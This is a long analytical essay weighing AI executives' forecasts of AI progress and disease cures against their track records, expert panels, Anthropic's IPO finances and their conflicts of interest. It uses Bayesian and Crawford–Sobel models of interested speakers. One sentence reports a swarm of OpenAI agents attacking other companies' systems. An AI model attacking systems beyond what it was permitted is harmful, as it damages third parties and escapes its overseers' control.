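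The best reply accepts every step of the argument but objects to the particular rule. A person can believe that AI will bring both extraordinary benefits and serious danger, and still think that a particular law would delay the benefits without reducing the danger. Amodei has some evidence for this from his own company. He says that when Anthropic commits in advance to a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. He therefore asked in January for rules that impose the least burden necessary. Opponents who reason this way have met the demand in the fifth step, but their objection depends on the details of the rule, and a forecast about curing cancer does little to support it.

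## How accurate have AI company leaders' forecasts been?

Nobody can score the forecasts of cures yet, because the earliest deadlines fall in the early 2030s. But enough of AI company leaders' other forecasts have come due to show a rough pattern. The leaders have predicted fairly well what AI would be able to do, though they often expected it a year or so too early. They have done worse at predicting how soon AI would change the world outside the computer, as a cure for cancer would.

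### Forecasts that have come due

Amodei's best-known testable forecast is about programming. In March 2025, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The six months ended in September 2025. A month later, Google, which was well placed to use AI for programming, said that AI generated nearly half of its code. At about the same time, Amodei said that his 90% forecast had already come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

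Anthropic gave investors a similar figure a year later, in the October 2026 filing for its stock market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code that September, and that the daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution or say how much of this code was used without human changes.

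Amodei was wrong about the industry and roughly right about his own company, where he could help make the forecast come true. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) concluded that the prediction had "failed utterly", and AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, marks it as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The prediction did miss its deadline, but someone who had believed Amodei and added a year would have understood where programming was going much better than someone who ignored him.

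Hassabis made the only forecast about medicine whose deadline has passed. In 2025 he said that Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment on 17 November, it described its first drug programmes as still heading "towards clinical trials".

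The new deadline is tight. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reported earlier in 2026 that the company had not yet filed its first application to test a drug in people, and in the United States a company normally has to wait 30 days after filing before it can start. A delay of a year or two is ordinary in drug development and doesn't indicate whether the drugs will work. But this delay came before human trials, in the stage where AI should help most. That stage also includes safety tests in animals, which take just as long no matter how quickly a computer designed the molecule.

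The leaders have been more clearly wrong about what companies and workers would do with AI. Altman thought AI agents might join the workforce in 2025, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, expected AI employees with their own company accounts and passwords to be working in large firms within a year. A year later, Futurism judged him wrong. Altman has admitted that he expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs than it has, and said "I'm delighted to be wrong about this", as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*.

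Mathematics is the clearest case of optimists forecasting better than experts. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems each with a $1 million prize, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

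The boldest forecasts predict when AI will surpass humans overall. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* includes several of these, most of which cannot be judged yet.

| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | None, since 2026 is only the earliest date | Open | Amodei |
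| Late 2024 | Musk: AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed | Gizmodo |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei: AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open | Gizmodo |
| Jan 2025 | Altman: AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| 2025 | Altman: AGI "probably" before President Trump's term ends | Jan 2029 | Open | Gizmodo |
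| 2025 | Hassabis: Isomorphic's drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed | CNA |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | Sept 2025 | Missed for the industry; over 90% at Anthropic in Sept 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations, Business Standard |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei: AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70–80% confident) | Mar 2027 to Mar 2029 | Open | Council on Foreign Relations |
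| Apr 2025 | Clinton: AI employees inside large companies | Apr 2026 | Missed | Futurism |
| Apr 2025 | Hassabis: the end of disease, maybe | About 2035 | Open | *60 Minutes* |
| May 2025 | Altman: AI may bring a new wave of scientific breakthroughs | End of 2026 | Right about mathematics, though he named climate, health and national security | Senate testimony, Todd |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis: Isomorphic's first clinical trials | End of 2026 | Open; still ahead on 17 November | CNA, Isomorphic Labs |
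| Sept 2026 | Amodei: AI could cure most major diseases | Sept 2031 to Sept 2036 | Open | *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| Nov 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president: real medical progress | Nov 2027 to May 2028 | Open | Brockman's own statement |

Brockman's forecast will be the next important one about medicine to reach its deadline, but "real progress" is so vague that he could probably declare success whatever happens. A fair test would be whether an AI-discovered drug clearly beats the existing treatment in a large trial.

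By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and found that only one came true. That count is a poor guide to the leaders' judgement because the sample is small, one of the five forecasts came from an academic, and the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions. The site also treats a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

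Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reached a much more favourable conclusion in October 2026, when he compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what AI had done since. He began with his own article of March 2025, then turned to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he had joined that August. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

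Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. The experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were the main group to err on the side of optimism, and "only a little". These are some of the forecasts he scored:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
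| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
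| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most of the panel, so the typical forecasts for the two tests were further off than his. The panel's experts were also too cautious about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert in 2025 saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. It also notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. So far the leaders have been more accurate than the panel on several of these measures.

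"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a slight overstatement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different survey, of forecasts for the end of 2025, and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on a test of hacking skill. Forecasters can evidently predict well a year ahead, at least on tests whose scores are already rising, and when they are wrong, they tend to underestimate progress.

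The more serious doubt is about what the benchmarks measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the best-known projections implied. Naam still calls the real abilities impressive. If he is right, a leader who forecasts benchmark results almost correctly can still be far wrong about useful work.

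Todd suggests assuming that whatever company leaders expect in six months will happen in six to 18 months. Amodei said his forecast about code would come true within six months, and Anthropic's figure of over 90% is for September 2026, exactly 18 months after he spoke. Hassabis expected Isomorphic's trials to begin within a year, so by Todd's rule they should begin by about the start of 2028.

Todd doesn't apply the rule to cures, where it would turn 5 to 10 years into anything from 5 to 30. There is little reason to think that errors in six-month forecasts grow in proportion over a decade. Amodei describes his own errors as fixed in size. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error that size ruins a six-month forecast but would hardly matter to a ten-year one. The larger risk for the medical forecasts is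 that Amodei is wrong about biology, which can't be judged from his record on AI.

### What the expert panel expects for health

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the health forecasts that the LEAP panel made in June and July 2026. The median forecasts are far below Amodei's, even assuming AI advances rapidly up to 2030.

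| Median expert forecast | Latest figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid progress would therefore prevent more than a million deaths a year from these three diseases, compared with slow progress. But half a million people would still die of them in 2050, long after the period in which Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infections. The two forecasts can both be right. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would be decisive because they blamed poverty and weak health systems for most of the deaths, and Amodei has also said that eradication depends on more than science.

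The forecasts for lifespan are harder to reconcile. Amodei's list included a doubling to about 150 years, while the panel expects 95 by the end of the century. The institute asked about period life expectancy, which is the average lifespan if people faced a single year's death rates throughout their lives. That measure would rise soon after a major cure reached patients, but demographers estimate that eliminating every cancer death would add only about three years, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. The panel's forecast, a gain of 16 years, is therefore compatible with defeating several major diseases, whereas a doubling would require medicine to slow ageing itself.

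The panel may well be too cautious again. Its experts mainly study or build AI, or work on AI policy and economics, so few know drug development well. The two columns also describe hypothetical scenarios, and it is hard to say which the panel considers more likely. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its description of a question about the pace of progress, on which panellists had predicted one another's answers, after critics complained.

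### From software to medicine

Todd's results don't settle whether to trust the panel or the leaders on health, because the forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were right about some of its effects. Most of them, Todd included, expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, similarly thinks that people in the industry have clearly been right that AI would improve very fast, but he sees little sign yet that it is transforming the world. Rapid cures would require AI both to improve quickly and to have large effects on the world.

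Amodei has cited an earlier forecast in support of a later one. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he had predicted models that could talk like people, help with programming and earn billions of dollars within five years, and that the same trends now pointed to AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners. The early forecast was an achievement. When he and colleagues at OpenAI published their evidence in 2020, few people believed that making models larger would get so far. But the trend they found relates a model's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it, and no comparable curve relates performance to the number of patients cured.

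In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, famously predicted that within five years computers would read scans better than radiologists and make the profession obsolete. Radiologists are still in demand. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton explained his mistake. He said that hospitals did more scans when AI made them cheaper to read, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who "never talked to people" and only interpreted scans.

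The growth in scanning is good news for patients, so it's no reason to doubt a forecast of cures. Hinton's other mistake, taking one task for the whole job, is more relevant. It is also an easy mistake to make about Hassabis's claim that AI could design drugs in weeks. Unlike Hinton, who was an outsider to radiology, Amodei spent years in biology. His 2024 essay discusses experiments, trials and regulators at length, so he hasn't overlooked the rest of the job, though he may have misjudged how long it takes.

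Someone who trusts the leaders could reply that sceptics said much the same about mathematics, where AI researchers were wrong by nearly three decades, though their reasons probably sounded sensible. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that AI can have original ideas, but it doesn't help much with the slow steps in medicine. AI developers can train a model on thousands of mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and measure its progress within weeks, while most drug trials take years to produce a single result.

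Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with ChatGPT's help, checked Amodei's medical list against the evidence available in June 2026. The best example of early results in people was rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the drug's target and the molecule. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after 12 weeks, while those on the placebo could breathe out slightly less. Insilico picked the molecule in early 2021 and published these results in mid-2025. Even with AI used at the start, it took more than four years to get a promising result from a small trial, and the drug would still need a larger one.

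Shimabukuro also describes a coronavirus vaccine, designed by computer simulation, that produced immune responses to several related viruses in a trial of 39 healthy volunteers. He concludes that AI is speeding up research but that the cures on Amodei's list are not on course for 2028–2033. His dates assume that powerful AI arrived in 2023. Amodei counts only from when powerful AI arrives, so the evidence from mid-2026 could show at most that the forecast had not started to come true.

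### Has the 5-to-10-year clock started?

Amodei's definition of powerful AI has several parts, and the models of late 2026 satisfy some of them much better than others.

The first is being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and his examples are biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. AI has met this standard in mathematics, where it has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Anthropic's use of Claude suggests that AI is at least close in programming. There is no similar evidence for biology, the field that matters most for cures. AlphaFold is a specialised tool, and no general-purpose model has yet made a discovery on the scale of CRISPR.

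Powerful AI must also be able to do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it better than the most capable humans. Today's models can browse the web, write messages, operate software and order goods, but Naam's data suggest that they are far from matching the best humans at messy everyday work.

AI models only partly meet the requirement to work alone for hours, days or weeks. By April 2026 the best models succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. The models also complete some much longer tasks, but less reliably. A biologist who hands over a month-long project needs a system that rarely makes errors it doesn't detect.

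AI models can already direct laboratory equipment. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned thousands of experiments in an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. This meets the definition, which requires only that the AI can control such equipment through a computer, though few laboratories are automated to this degree.

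The remaining parts concern numbers, speed and cooperation. Models write far faster than people, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked other companies' systems in July showed that many copies can work together. Amodei expected enough computing power for millions of copies by about 2027. The Blaze's *Anthropic files IPO paperwork as company jockeys for AI dominance amid losses* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes building "millions" of "virtual collaborators". The article presents the country of geniuses as something the company still hopes to achieve.

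By Amodei's own definition of powerful AI, the period his forecast covers had probably not begun by early December 2026. Anthropic seems to agree. Reuters read a draft of the filing and described powerful AI as "on the horizon" in an analysis published in The Straits Times, *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*. Anthropic can see its own unreleased models, so the existence of stronger systems inside the company is a weak objection. Amodei's statement that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" was not wrong, because he gave only the earliest date.

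The forecast period may not start at a single moment, though. A model that excelled at biology and could run a laboratory for weeks would speed up medical research even if it wrote novels poorly, so the forecast period for medicine could start before a model meets the whole definition. Progress could also speed up gradually as models meet one part after another. The most direct test is how fast biology is advancing, and Amodei acknowledged in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress every year.

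In March 2025 he forecast that AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners would arrive between March 2027 and March 2029. If the 5 to 10 years start then, they end between 2032 and 2039, up to about two and a half years later than his September 2026 phrase "next 5–10 years" implies. He was only 70–80% confident that such AI would arrive on that schedule. Anyone who shares that confidence but has some doubt that AI can speed up biology tenfold should give the cures a lower probability than that.

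## How far does financial interest weaken the forecasts?

Amodei's record on AI can't settle whether he is right about biology, and few people can check the biology themselves. Everyone else has to decide how much to trust his forecast. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all gain money or influence from being believed.

### What the speakers gain

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic intends to spend most of the money on computing, staff and other running costs, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). In a video for investors nine days before trading began, Amodei made his most confident forecast of cures.

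Amodei's own stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters estimate in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. If a confident forecast raised the share price by 1%, he would be $200 million richer on paper. The seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). He would then keep about $40 million of that gain and give the rest to charity. The pledge greatly reduces his personal interest in a high share price, but someone who wants to do good with the money still has a reason to want more of it. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, which comes to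 nearly $2 billion.

Anthropic needs its staff to believe in the work too. Mint cites an estimate that about 2,800 employees hold at least $1 million in vested equity, so they need a reason besides money to stay. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, cites an unnamed person familiar with the company's biology work, who said Anthropic wants to tackle neglected diseases before its staff and the public lose faith that AI is worth the loss of jobs and possibly human lives.

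Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense. The company has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so it can pay these bills only if revenue keeps growing very fast or investors keep supplying money. Investors will supply it more readily if they expect AI to transform medicine.

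Some of Anthropic's suppliers share this interest. Alongside the public offering, seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Observer points out that several of them also sell the chips and cloud services Anthropic would need to expand. Google therefore gains if people believe either Amodei or Hassabis.

Altman's financial interest is less clear. He told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. But the company he runs needs enormous investment and has put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. He has also invested $180 million of his own money in Retro Biosciences, a start-up that hopes to add ten years to healthy human life.

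Hassabis has the most direct financial interest in medicine, because he founded and runs Isomorphic Labs. The company had no outside investors until March 2025, when it raised $600 million, according to The Pharma Letter. The following month, he predicted the possible end of disease on *60 Minutes*. In May 2026 the company raised another $2.1 billion, and he described its "mission to solve all disease" in the announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The November round of $5 billion brought the total to $7.7 billion. Isomorphic Labs announced that the new investors included Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote the 2023 manifesto against slowing AI.

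Anthropic and OpenAI have since bought drug businesses. Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock for the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio and has built a laboratory for physical experiments near San Francisco. In July 2026 it bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company that was developing a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy. NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic* reports that Mithril's projects became the first in Anthropic's drug pipeline. Amodei may well have been sincere when he called for faster drug approval in June, but his company now owns potential drugs that would benefit from it. In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a platform that helps drugmakers coordinate the steps of development. In its announcement, OpenAI says that going from a drug target to approval usually takes 10 to 15 years and presents its tools as a way to get treatments to patients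 sooner.

Drug sales are probably not yet the main financial motive for these forecasts. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, says Anthropic hasn't figured out how to make its life sciences work lucrative, and that coding is its best-proven business. In CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, he adds that a company whose AI helped cure a long-standing disease would earn "a ton more trust". That trust could help the company when lawmakers decide how strictly to regulate it. Looser regulation would save all three companies money and time, although Amodei has asked for stricter regulation and all three leaders support a slower pace.

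### What Anthropic told investors in writing

Anthropic made a more cautious claim about cures in its securities filing than Amodei made before and after it.

| Statement in 2026 | Claim | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's post on X, August | It "will actually be possible" to cure most human disease | About 5–10 years |
| Anthropic's filing, October | AI will speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and others | None in the passage on cures |
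| Amodei's video for investors, November | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past" | Less than a decade |

In the filing, Anthropic commits itself to faster research but treats cures as only a possibility. It is just as careful about what Claude has already done. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage about a newly discovered "molecular machine", which the company says "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing".

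One reason for the difference is legal. People who buy shares in an American offering can sue if the registration statement misleads them about an important fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress has shielded many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in a company's first public offering. Amodei's video also carried some legal risk, but he said "I think", and an opinion is hard to prove false. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery.

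The version of the claim that Anthropic was willing to make in the filing, where a mistake could be expensive, has no deadline. This does not mean that Amodei privately believes only that version, because lawyers hedge nearly everything in such a document, whatever the chief executive thinks.

Anthropic also admits to a conflict of interest, telling investors that encouraging AI's wider benefits and preventing its harms is "to some degree in tension" with the incentives of a for-profit company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its board. The company's legal form also requires it to balance profit against the public benefit. These arrangements might influence how Anthropic develops a model, but no trustee is responsible for checking its chief executive's forecasts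 about cancer.

### What is an interested promise worth?

Suppose that someone gives rapid cures a 10% chance and then hears an AI executive predict them. How much the prediction should change their mind depends on how much likelier the executive would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability,

new probability = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

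where p is the probability beforehand, a is the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, and b is the chance that the speaker would make it if it were false. Compare a fairly careful speaker with a promoter:

| Speaker | Would make the claim if true | Would make it if false | Probability after the claim | Probability if the speaker declines to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
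| Promoter | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |

The careful speaker's prediction more than doubles the probability, while the promoter's barely changes it. Even if the promoter is sincere, people learn little from a claim they would have heard whether or not it was true. They learn much more if the promoter declines to make it. Amodei's admission in July that AI was not yet speeding up science tenfold is therefore better evidence than most of his promises, because he had a strong incentive to say the opposite.

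Financial interest affects this calculation only by changing a and b. A forecast from a billionaire who predicts cures only after strong evidence is therefore more informative than one from an unpaid enthusiast who predicts them every week. Three promoters speaking independently would raise the probability from 10% to only 16%, whereas three careful speakers would raise it to 75%.

Financial interest probably weakens Amodei's later forecasts more than his earlier ones. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he explained that he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI because he thought companies that did so could sound like propagandists, and that it was "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a financial expression for praising investments you already own. A forecast from someone who usually holds back deserves more weight. He had a financial interest even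 then, since Anthropic depended on outside investment and Amazon announced another $4 billion for it the following month. But the essay contained many caveats that a promoter would have left out. By November 2026 he was speaking in a video meant to interest people in buying shares, where almost any chief executive would have been optimistic.

The same reasoning applies to the exact numbers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, is the classic analysis of messages that carry no penalty and can't be checked. In its model, an expert knows a fact that a listener doesn't. The expert sends a message, and the listener then decides how much to do. Both want the decision to depend on the truth, but the expert always wants somewhat more done than the truth justifies.

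In their main example, the truth t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to choose an action y equal to t, and the expert wants it to equal t + b, where b is the expert's bias. Their payoffs are

listener: −(y − t)²  expert: −(y − t − b)²

Suppose an expert rates how much AI will speed up medicine on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as anyone hopes), and wants listeners to believe a number 0.1 higher than the true one. If listeners took the expert's number at face value, the expert would add 0.1 to it. Listeners would learn to subtract 0.1, so the expert would add more, and soon listeners could learn nothing from an exact number.

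A less precise message can still be credible. Suppose the expert calls the speed-up "small" if t is below 0.3 and "large" if it is above. Listeners respond with the average for each range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If t is exactly 0.3, the expert would like them to choose 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so neither message is better for the expert. The expert prefers to say "small" when t is lower and "large" when it is higher, so both messages are honest. More generally, the expert can usefully send N different messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias. Listeners should ignore the expert once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale.

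On this view, people can reasonably take "5 to 10 years" to mean "soon" but shouldn't base policy on the difference between five and ten. The model assumes that the expert knows the truth, whereas Amodei doesn't know how fast biology will advance. It also assumes that speakers can exaggerate without consequences. But a false claim can lead to lawsuits, damage a reputation or drive away good staff, so speakers have some reason to be accurate. That reason is weaker for a forecast about 2036, because nobody can prove it wrong for ten years.

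### Choosing between the AI leaders and the drug executives

People who can't judge the biology also have to decide what to make of the drug executives, most of whom doubt the forecasts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this kind of problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and he listed five kinds of evidence:

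- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the qualifications they have awarded
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice may not understand an argument but can still notice whether an expert answers objections. Amodei does well by this measure, since his 2024 essay raised most of the problems with clinical trials before his critics did. Altman has given almost no argument to assess. The drug executives mostly offered judgements from experience, although the Vertex test of about 50 AI companies was evidence. Goldman warns that a smooth reply may show only that someone is good at debating, and this warning applies to Amodei because he is an unusually good writer.

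Goldman thinks agreement counts only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru tells them, a thousand followers provide no more evidence than one. The AI leaders don't follow one another, but Amodei used to work for OpenAI, and all three men sell the same kind of technology. People who doubted that AI would transform the world were also unlikely to end up running an AI company. The leaders' agreement is therefore unsurprising, and disagreement would have been more informative. The drug executives' agreement has a similar problem, because they all spent their careers in an industry where most drug candidates fail and progress takes years.

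Hassabis and Amodei have strong scientific qualifications, but neither has taken a drug through clinical trials to approval. Jeff Leiden of Vertex and George Yancopoulos of Regeneron have, so they are better qualified to judge how long that takes, but not what AI will be able to do by 2030.

The drug executives have mixed interests. They might play down a technology whose makers hope to transform their industry, but many of them are also paying for it. Rawat reports that AstraZeneca agreed to pay the AI drug developer Insitro $40 million upfront and about $1.46 billion more if the work reaches milestones. Pascal Soriot, who runs AstraZeneca, would therefore like AI drug discovery to succeed, which makes his doubts about curing cancer somewhat more credible. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis made his modest forecast despite his seat on Anthropic's board.

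Less than 3% of the possible total in the Insitro deal is guaranteed. Eli Lilly's agreement with Isomorphic is similar, with $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion to follow. These terms show that companies with money at risk want results before they pay most of the total, even when a laboratory looks promising. Drugmakers often buy early research this way, so the terms aren't evidence of special doubt about AI.

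Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, and the AI leaders have predicted what AI can do more accurately than how quickly it changes the world outside the computer. A forecast of cures within ten years depends both on what future models can do and on how long it takes to turn a discovery into a medicine. Taken together, Goldman's tests favour the AI leaders on the first question and the drug executives on the second.

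### Are the warnings advertising too?

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and Altman agreed. Michael Burry, the investor best known for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, asked people to consider "how self-serving it is". According to Asianet Newsable, he argued that competition was "coming up fast" and that a slowdown would help the leading companies. He also thought that talk of dangerous AI could provide useful "hype & puffery" before those companies sold shares to the public.

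Others have made similar charges since at least 2023. That spring, Altman and Hassabis signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CNN quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought such "imaginary science fiction scenarios" could distract regulators from copyright disputes and the exploitation of workers. She also thought the executives were presenting themselves as the only people who could control the technology. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, believed the motives were mixed and some of the executives were genuinely worried.

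If these critics are right, warnings about AI can promote a company's product just as promises can. A model that could end civilisation or cure cancer would have to be extremely powerful, so an investor who hears either claim may conclude that the company will be worth a fortune. Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI as a "positioning statement" for Anthropic and called its timing "marketing-grade", because Claude received an update the same day. The timing is weak evidence, since AI companies release updates so often that almost any essay would appear close to one. But Quartz was right that Amodei was asking for limits on a technology his company was racing to sell.

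Anthropic's offering fits the theory in some ways. The company devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX devoted 38 pages to risks when it went public in June, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mint also notes that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". Investors pushed the shares up 17% on the first day.

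Ordinary legal and financial motives could also explain these facts. A company that warns investors about a danger is harder to sue if that danger occurs, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. Investors may have bought the shares despite the warnings because revenue was growing quickly.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most safety problems as ordinary ones, to make Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic softened its warnings for prospective investors. That would count against Burry's theory, because a company that believed talk of extinction attracted investors would have emphasized it more.

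The self-interest explanation is also untestable if it treats promises of cures and warnings of disaster as promotion and calls to slow down as attacks on competitors, because no statement could then count against it. To be testable, it has to predict that leaders will avoid saying certain things. A reasonable version predicts that they will talk freely about dangers that make AI look powerful but avoid those that make it look unreliable or badly made, which was roughly Bender's complaint. Amodei's admission in July that AI is not yet delivering is a small piece of evidence against this version, since it makes the product look weaker.

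Warnings can also hurt the company that makes them. President Trump called the September warnings a hoax, and a company gains little from annoying a government that can regulate it. Anthropic's filing lists a public backlash and stricter rules after a serious safety incident among the risks to its business. A warning does the company more harm if it leads to a binding rule than if it leads only to headlines. Burry could answer that a rule may hurt smaller rivals even more. That is a fair reason to check who would bear the costs of each proposal, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

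Burry and the other critics are not neutral either. In 2025 his fund disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir, two companies whose share prices depended heavily on enthusiasm for AI, so he could gain if people decided that the enthusiasm was hype. Neither his bets nor Amodei's Anthropic shares prove that their arguments are wrong. Anyone can examine the argument that a coordinated slowdown protects the leading companies, or check how many patients a trial of a very effective drug would need, regardless of who makes the claim.

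Financial interest weakens a forecast where people have to take the speaker's word. In Amodei's argument for rapid cures, that applies mainly to his guess that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology happen ten times faster, and to anything he says about models that only Anthropic can see. It applies much less to his reasoning about why some experiments have to happen in sequence.

### What could tell sincerity from promotion?

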